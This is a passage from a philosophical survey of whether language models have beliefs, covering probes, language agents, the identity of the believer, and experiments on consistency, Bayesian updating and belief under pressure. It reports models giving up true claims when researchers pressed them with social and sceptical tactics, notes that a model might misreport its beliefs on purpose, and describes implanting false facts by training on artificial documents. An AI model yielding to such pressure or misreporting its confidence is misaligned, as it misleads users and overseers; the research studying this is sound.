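Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful for the same reason. It lets us say that Anthropic's language model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without crediting it with beliefs like ours. But even the satnav that "thinks" the car is on the old road might have a quasi-belief. Chalmers doesn't claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs, so this is no objection to the definition, but it does mean that showing a model quasi-believes something doesn't by itself show that the model believes it. An interpretationist will say that belief requires nothing more, while other philosophers will want to know what is going on inside the model.

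### Four standards for an inner belief

Representationalists require an inner state that is about the bridge and plays the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go through several theories of what makes a state represent something, including theories like Dretske's that appeal to its function, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. Even if they are right, a representation needn't be a belief, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out. The paper suggests that beliefs differ from other representations in their standard of correctness. A language model's states may not share that standard, because training to predict text rewards states that help the model continue a flat-earther's blog in the flat-earther's style, whether or not the blog is true.

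Herrmann and Levinstein think that this sort of doubt confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and our ancestors did so partly by getting many things right. A model could likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. So they propose to look inside for something that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. Ramsey's method of measuring confidence by choices won't do, they say, because a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. (They were writing in 2024, when models did little besides produce text. Systems that carry out long tasks on a computer now give an observer more behaviour to go on.)

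One way to look inside a model is with a probe, a separate program that uses only the model's internal numbers to predict whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for whatever a probe finds, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to know. Suppose a probe reads "Paris is in France" as true but gets half of equally familiar facts wrong. Whatever it has found can't explain why the model answers such questions so well. We can use only settled facts for this test, so string theory and free will are no good.
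- **Coherence.** The readings should fit together, and they should cover sentences built with "and" or "not". They fail if "The cup is to the right of the dog" comes out true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" comes out false.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the numbers should work across subjects. A probe that can tell truth from falsehood for the sizes of numbers, but not for the locations of cities, fails this standard.
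- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation in producing its output. Suppose researchers change the internal numbers so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using what they changed. If it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason as before, it probably wasn't.

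Meeting one standard isn't enough. Most Westerners believe nearly all the settled facts in a test, so a probe could detect what most Westerners believe instead of what is true and still look accurate. Requiring accuracy also gives odd results in unusual cases. A model trained entirely on forged encyclopedias would be wrong about nearly everything, but we might still want to say that it believed what it had read. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it might be better to ask whether such a model's beliefs were reasonable. They prefer accuracy in general because it is easier to test and better explains success.

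Uniformity seems the least essential to belief. If Ruth's brain stored facts about numbers in one way and facts about cities in another, she would still believe both. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard, and they allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. Use is closest to what functionalists mean by the role of belief. But Sam can also use the thought that the bridge is closed when he is only imagining it, and a model writing about vampires presumably relies on something that marks what is true *in the story*. A probe for belief would have to distinguish truth in the story from actual truth.

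### Agents that write down what they believe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for belief is stronger for *language agents*, larger programs that include a language model. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file of English sentences, which begins with a short life story and grows as the program adds what the agent observes. The language model scores these memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions.

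The agent meets the conditions of several accounts. She acts in ways that would bring the party about if her stored sentences were true, as Stalnaker requires. An interpreter who ignored the party would find little to connect her conversations. The sentences have meanings and help cause what she does, which is most of what Fodor required, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that her language of thought is English. She also fits Lewis's platitudes, because her designers made her memories and goals work together much as they do in common-sense psychology. A psychofunctionalist might still deny that she has beliefs, because the program is organised so differently from a human mind.

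The files can't hold everything the agent believes, though. If she plans the party for 14 February because that is Valentine's Day, and no sentence in her file gives the date, the language model must have supplied it. The stored sentences also have no effect until the model reads them. If a fault made the model take "The café is closed" to mean that the café was open, the agent would go there for coffee, and we'd hesitate to say that she believed what was in her file. So the English sentences make some of the agent's beliefs easy to find, but we still have to ask what the language model contributes.

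### The case for and the case against

Beckmann and Butlin cite Cappelen and Dever (2025) among the philosophers who argue that models really have mental states because attributing such states to them is so useful for explaining and predicting what they do. *Are language models rational?* gives what it calls the easiest argument that models have beliefs. Models can tell us that Paris is the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know this, and whatever knows something believes it.

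The word "know" proves little, since we also say that a satnav "knows" the way. *Are language models rational?* similarly says that carrying information isn't enough for belief. But a satnav can only give directions, while a language model can use the fact about Paris to plan a diplomat's trip, correct a pupil's homework, or explain a joke about the French government. Representationalists think that a belief should be available for many purposes in this way, so the range of uses is evidence that the model has beliefs.

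The best-known warning against saying that language models have beliefs is Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). It argues that words like "believes" encourage us to see these systems as more human than they are, and that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because, at bottom, it only predicts sequences. If Shanahan meant that no predictor could have beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein's point about goals and means is a good answer. But in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says that people have misread him as a reductionist. He finds it misleading to speak of a language model's beliefs because, strictly speaking, the model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. As these systems become more sophisticated, he thinks, talk of belief needs fewer caveats. On this reading, he disagrees with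 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini less than one might expect.

A different objection is that models only play parts. On a view Shanahan helped develop, a model can continue a text as a physician, a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist. The model doesn't hold the villain's beliefs, just as an actor playing Iago doesn't hold Iago's. Similarly, *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats talking with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe.

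Comparing a language model to an actor doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, because actors have beliefs of their own. A man playing a doctor in an improvised scene relies on what he believes about medicine. A model playing a doctor must also get its information about medicine from somewhere, and perhaps it uses the same information when it plays a quack who gets everything wrong. But an actor drops the part after the scene, while a model may always be playing a part when it talks. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the parts aren't all equal, because developers train a model to return to one character, the helpful assistant. That makes it more reasonable to look for lasting beliefs in the assistant than in a villain who appears for a paragraph.

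Ruth has a belief about a particular bridge, though she has never seen it. She heard about it from a man at a petrol station, and her sister's chatbot got its information from the people who inspected the bridge, by way of the council's notice. Such indirect contact may be enough for a model to have beliefs about the world, even though it has only ever dealt with words. Steffen Koch makes this kind of argument about names. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he thinks that the names in a model's answers refer to things through the people who used those names in the training data. The paper itself denies that models belong to such chains of speakers, but holds that what models produce can be meaningful and true through the intentions of the models' designers.

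*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* takes the opposite view, arguing that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that models can't plausibly have them. We could accept this about a model's words and still ask whether its inner states are beliefs, since a dog may have beliefs without meaning anything by its bark. Anyone who uses the argument against belief also needs an independent reason to think that models lack intentions, because whether they have intentions is much the same question as whether they have beliefs. A text-only model's lack of contact with the world gives us more reason to doubt that it has Ruth's idea of how a bridge looks than to doubt that it can believe a bridge is closed.

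### Who would be doing the believing?

If there is a belief about the bridge, it must belong to something. Suppose that while the sister reads her notices, a man in another town asks the same chatbot for help with a story in which the bridge is open. The same model is handling both conversations, and perhaps thousands more.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the view that the model is the believer, because the model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs fits it. Goldstein and Lederman agree with the last point. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may run on computers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

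That leaves an *instance*, the model together with the text of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares an instance to an online shopping cart, which is real and still holds your books when you come back, even though the shop's computers may be all over the world. The sister's instance could then believe that the bridge is closed while the man's instance has no opinion. Both might believe that Paris is in France, because both use the same weights.

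Because a company's system sometimes switches to a different model partway through a conversation, Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance. They point out that a model predicts the next token using results that attention carries forward from earlier tokens, as well as the words themselves. In one fairly small model, the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links. When asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line. If a different model took over partway through the line, it would get the words but not that plan, and might end the line with "habit". But when the same model resumes on another computer, it processes the conversation again and rebuilds nearly the same inner states.

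This is also their answer to Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion because so little connects one step of a conversation to the next. The links between steps are good evidence against that view if beliefs are representations. They matter less to an interpretationist, who may be willing to attribute beliefs to a thread as long as its answers remain consistent.

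But an instance can change character. A user may persuade the assistant to play a villain who says that the bridge is open and urges everyone to cross. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two more candidates for the believer, both based on a *persona*, a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The first is an instance for as long as it keeps to one persona. The second is the model in a given persona, across all the conversations in which that persona appears. They cite early evidence that what a model represents as true can itself depend on its persona, which would make it harder to say that one believer is playing both parts. But the second candidate fits the sister's belief badly, because the helpful assistant has read the notices in her conversation but has never heard of the bridge in countless others. The instance, perhaps limited to one persona, seems a better candidate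 for believing what it learns during a conversation.

### Belief without consciousness

None of this settles whether a language model is conscious, but on many accounts it needn't be conscious to have beliefs. Narrow dispositionalists, interpretationists and most functionalists and representationalists define belief without mentioning experience. Hume and Russell made belief a kind of feeling, and Smithies thinks it is at least a disposition to feel convinced. On their views, something that couldn't feel couldn't have beliefs. Pautz also ties belief partly to experience. On Schwitzgebel's account, an unconscious model would be a borderline case of a believer.

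Even if something in a chatbot were conscious, it might not be what has the beliefs. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks that the only plausible candidates for consciousness are the hardware and the single pass of calculation that produces one token. Neither is a good candidate for believing that the bridge is closed, because the hardware also processes other people's conversations and the pass ends before the chatbot has finished its sentence.

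## Do language models' answers and choices fit together as beliefs would?

If the sister's chatbot believes the bridge is closed, its answers and advice should fit together. It shouldn't say the bridge is nearly certain to be closed and then send her over it, or give a different answer when she rewords the question. Interpretationists and dispositionalists hold that belief depends on this kind of fit, and researchers can test for it without looking inside the model.

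### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models read profiles of patients who might have chronic kidney disease, transcripts of Werewolf (a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf), and descriptions of social science experiments whose results they had to predict. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

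The model received 16 different prompts for each case. In three, it had to judge how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease, by giving a number, choosing a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or picking a range of probabilities. In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One was a plain question about whether to screen the patient. Four included a probability at which to start screening, four involved a bet, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

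Smolin and Wilder matched the numbers so that the last three kinds of prompt posed the same problem. For example, the instruction might be to screen anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of the disease. The matching bet wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. At a 10 per cent chance, the bet's average result is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so it is worth taking only above that probability. In the third version, missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one, which gives the same threshold.

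They then asked whether one hidden number for each patient could predict all 16 answers. They called it *z* and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted the equation

logit Pr(act) = *a* + *b* logit(*z*).

Pr(act) is the probability that the model chooses to act, for example by recommending screening. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The numbers *a* and *b* depend only on the prompt, and *z* depends only on the patient. Because *b* must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) equals −*a*/*b*, and a larger *b* makes its behaviour change more sharply around that threshold. To fix the scale, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probabilities a model states are scattered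 around *z*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 4.4 and *b* is 2 for the 10 per cent prompt, and that the model's answers to the three probability questions about a 70-year-old man imply a *z* of about 0.2. The logit of 0.2 is about −1.39, so the right-hand side is 4.4 − 2.78, or about 1.6, and the predicted chance that the model recommends screening is about 84 per cent. The table compares this with a model that has the same threshold but a *b* of 8.

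| Degree of belief (*z*) | Chance of screening if *b* = 2 | Chance of screening if *b* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 99.8% |

The weaker models behaved more like the middle column, with choices that moved in the right direction as *z* rose, but only loosely. The strongest models came closer to the last column. They almost always acted when *z* was above a threshold and almost never when it was below.

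Smolin and Wilder tested the equation by fitting it on some cases and predicting others. They used the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, and then used the decisions to predict the probability answers. One measure of accuracy is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases that a model answered differently. Guessing would rank half of these pairs correctly. The predictions ranked roughly 80 to 95 per cent of them correctly for highly capable models, and much less for less capable ones. Giving each case a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

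The equation might have succeeded by fitting the quirks of each prompt. To check this, Smolin and Wilder also used it to predict answers to a kind of decision prompt, and answers in a domain, that they had left out of the fitting. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for the weaker ones.

For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. An observer can therefore get a fairly good estimate of such a model's confidence by asking it. This works less well with weak models.

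Weak models were also sensitive to how the problem was framed. Many needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one, although Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model they examined. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models can still have degrees of belief but don't turn them reliably into probabilities. Similarly, if a friend says "definitely" whenever he thinks something is fairly likely, we can learn what he means and predict him well.

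On an interpretationist account, this is good evidence that strong models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. But each question concerned a yes-or-no unknown and called for a single decision, and most of the prompts gave the model a goal. The study is therefore weaker evidence about whether models have desires of their own, which interpretationists usually attribute together with beliefs, or whether their beliefs guide them through a long task.

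The study also takes successful prediction as its test. A kidney-risk calculator could have a fixed rule for answering each of the 16 prompts. One number would then predict its answers perfectly, but few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. The comparison is a little unfair, because the language models answered predictably in three unrelated domains and from ordinary English. Still, a representationalist would want to know what produced the answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

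### Beliefs that form during a conversation

The prompts asked the models to reason before they answered. A model might therefore have estimated the patient's risk afresh each time and reached roughly the same figure. In that case it would have had a steady tendency to form the same belief, like Hume's traveller before he reached the river, rather than one belief that lasted through all 16 answers.

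A further experiment supports this view. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They then had the model continue each passage five times, giving a probability each time. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from which passage it was continuing. For example, one passage might lead to suspicion that a player was the werewolf, while another from the same model about the same transcript led to doubt.

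They also checked whether answers that followed one passage could predict the model's other answers. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same passage, but answers that followed a different passage usually still helped. So instances of a model seem to share tendencies that come from its weights, and each can also reach its own view by reasoning.

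The probabilities that models give show a similar pattern. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in different conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1. Within a single conversation, the stronger models' probabilities were mostly coherent. We would expect this if the believer is an instance, as the previous section suggested. Similarly, if one person thinks a bridge is 60 per cent likely to be closed and another thinks it is 30 per cent likely, they disagree without either being inconsistent.

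### Betting against one's own opinion

Suppose a doctor says that two patients each have a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but she orders a scan for only one of them. If the patients she picks this way usually turn out to be the sick ones, she knows more about their risk than she stated.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks with 200 cases each. A model gave the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and in another it decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to say.

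In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test showed that the model's decision added information about the patient's true condition beyond its stated probability, though often only a little. Using the decision as well as the probability to predict who was ill reduced the error by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's choices moved towards diagnosing the condition as its stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations, and in one they moved away from it.

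This broadly agrees with Smolin and Wilder's study, which Wilder designed partly around the same two tests. A strong model's stated probability is a good but incomplete summary of what guides its choices. According to Yamin and colleagues, passing the tests would mean that a nearly rational agent with the stated belief could have behaved in the same way, but a sufficiently sophisticated model that misreported its beliefs on purpose might also pass.

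Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a much larger mismatch. They tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model first gave its confidence that an event would happen. In another conversation, it saw market odds and was supposed to bet in line with that confidence. If it had said 60 per cent and the market said 45, it should have bet that the event would happen. At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more often than not. The models did understand the task, since all but one consistently chose the better side of a bet on a fair coin.

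A change of mind on seeing the odds doesn't explain the mismatch well, because someone who moves part of the way from 60 per cent towards the market's 45 should still bet that the event will happen. Random variation doesn't explain it well either. A model's choices of side had a correlation of about 90 per cent between trials where Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its money and trials where they told it to maximise the logarithm of its money. The betting prompt seems to have drawn out a fairly stable opinion that differed from the one the model gave when asked directly.

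That counts against these models having had a single degree of belief about each event. It doesn't contradict the results for GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model that Smolin and Wilder offered bets without any market odds. The two studies also partly agree about capability. Pal and colleagues found that models that did better on a task tended to act more consistently on it, with an average correlation of 0.51. Consistency was much less closely related to calibration, with a correlation of only 0.17. (A calibrated forecaster is right about 70 per cent of the time when claiming to be 70 per cent sure.) A model's confidence can therefore match its accuracy even if the model doesn't act consistently with that confidence.

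*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, models kept answering questions they should have declined. Their stated confidence was often informative, and a simple rule based on it would have avoided large losses. Price's man who missed the 4.45 also failed to act on what he believed, but that was a single lapse. If a model's confidence regularly fails to guide what it does, functionalists have a reason to doubt that this confidence plays the role of belief.

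### When new evidence arrives

A believer should also change its mind by the right amount. Suppose Sam thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the bridge is closed, and then sees cars turning back. If he is six times as likely to see this when the bridge is closed as when it is open, then by Bayes' theorem he should multiply his odds by six. His odds that the bridge is closed go from 1:3 to 6:3, and his credence rises to about 67 per cent.

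How closely models follow Bayes' theorem when they update depends heavily on the model and the method. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* compared models from five families that had been trained only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models answering without a stage of written reasoning couldn't update accurately even in a simple invented setting. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models that reason first also made errors, overreacting to new data and seeming to lose most of what they had started with after the first result.

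Models' opinions can also change without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, their probabilities drifted over the early answers, even though repeating a question provides no evidence about its answer.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rule of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world wrongly. If Sam is badly mistaken about how often drivers turn back before an open bridge, he will reach a bad conclusion even if his arithmetic is perfect, and an experienced driver's hunch may be more accurate.

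People break the same rules, as Ruth's sister did when she thought about her team's match, so none of this shows that models lack beliefs. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' errors resembled human ones.

Yamin and colleagues' results help explain how a model can act in line with its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are incoherent. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and then for the probability given each possible value of some further fact. The average of the second set, weighted by how likely each value was, should equal the first answer. The models typically missed by much more than a simple statistical program did, and those that had done well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Acting on a probability is evidently a different ability from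 keeping one's probabilities consistent. Acting on them matters for belief on most accounts, while consistency matters mainly for whether a believer's credences are rational.

### Giving way under pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested how firmly models hold five claims that almost nobody doubts: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation began with a false claim, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model without offering any real evidence for the claim. They appealed to friendship, raised sceptical doubts, exploited earlier concessions, or argued about the argument itself. They stopped when the model accepted the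 falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

The researchers found conversations that ended this way across the models they tested. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the researchers persuaded them that friends must trust each other. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at first rejected the claim that the Earth is flat, but affirmed it when pressed about their reliance on scientific sources they couldn't check. Some of the newer models took longer to persuade and resisted tactics that had worked on older ones.

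Hume noticed that people can find no fault in a sceptical argument and still believe as before. In the sceptical conversations, by contrast, some of the models gave up claims about the Moon landings, or even arithmetic, after conceding that they had no real knowledge. If a belief is a state with a steady influence, as Loeb reads Hume, this is evidence that the models did not firmly believe those claims throughout the conversation.

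But a model that says the Earth is flat may only be agreeing with its user. Marcus thought that people could sincerely assent to something without believing it, and they can certainly do so insincerely. Sam would say that the bridge was closed if someone offered a thousand pounds for saying it. One way to test the model would be to ask it, a few lines later, for the shortest route by air from Sydney to Santiago. If it described a path across the far south of a globe, it would be saying that the Earth is flat but still reasoning about routes as if the Earth were round.

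The design also limits the conclusion, because the researchers looked for conversations that would break a model's commitment, and finding one doesn't tell us how often ordinary pressure succeeds. Sokol and colleagues claim only that these commitments don't behave like core beliefs under the conditions they tested. They don't claim that a model would give up a trivial fact just as readily, or that models have no core beliefs. Their test is harder than Smolin and Wilder's in one respect, because the model has to keep its opinion while someone argues against it. Smolin and Wilder tested whether an opinion shows up in the same way when nobody is arguing. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

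### Looking inside for what a model takes to be true

Representationalists would rather settle the question by looking inside the model for the belief. Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022, and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell in 2023, reported that probes could often tell true sentences from false ones from a model's internal numbers alone. Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four standards in the previous section, found that such probes failed on sentences containing "not".

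Those probes therefore fell short on coherence, which is a serious failure. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true but gets "Paris is not in Germany" wrong may be detecting which words usually go together. Yamin and colleagues add that many probes are trained on sentences that researchers have labelled true or false, so some of the information in a probe may have come from the researchers.

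More recent work has compared models' internal representations with their outputs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played games in which they had to keep updating their beliefs with incomplete information. In the early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from inside the models followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. The updating got worse over long games. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which probes detect errors that a model's confidence does not reflect.

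These results suggest that a model's statements can be a poor guide to the information it has, which would help explain the mismatches that Pal and colleagues found. The results don't yet identify a belief, however. A doctor may be able to tell from a patient's pulse that he is lying, but the pulse isn't what he believes. To count as a belief, the internal state must also affect what the model does, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires.

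A model also has to distinguish what it takes to be true from what it is merely told or asked to suppose. Sokol and colleagues report that simple probes can detect what a model attributes to different characters in a story, so models seem to keep some track of who believes what. They also describe work by other researchers who can detect from a model's internal activity whether it is relying on its training or on the text in front of it, but models are inconsistent about which they follow when the two conflict. That choice matters for belief. When the council's notice contradicts an old guidebook in the training data, the sister needs the chatbot to go by the notice.

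### Facts put there on purpose

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and see how widely the model applies it. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in models. They tested whether a model used the claim in related problems several steps away, and whether it stood by the claim when challenged or told to examine it critically. They also used probes to test whether the model represented the claim in the same way as things it had learned in the ordinary way.

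Training a model on many artificial documents that treated a claim as true often implanted the claim deeply, while stating it in a prompt or directly editing a few of the model's weights did not. The implanted claim could then function much like the model's genuine knowledge. But claims that contradicted basic facts about the world tended to be fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

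These tests come closer to measuring belief as functionalists understand it than counting correct answers does. Suppose someone trains a model to repeat that a certain bridge closed in 1990. If the model recites the date but still includes the bridge in a history of traffic in 2005, it has only learned to repeat a sentence. If it leaves the bridge out, explains why the ferry became busier and defends the date when challenged, it can use the claim for many purposes, and the claim plays much of the role that a belief plays in a person. The method also avoids one weakness of the earlier probes, because researchers know when the model acquired the claim and can compare the model before and after training.

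We would expect the fragile cases if a model's information is connected in this way. A model can accept a claim about one bridge without changing much else, because little else conflicts with it. But a claim that objects fall upwards conflicts with what the model has learned about rain, stairs and cricket, and a few thousand invented documents have to outweigh all of that.
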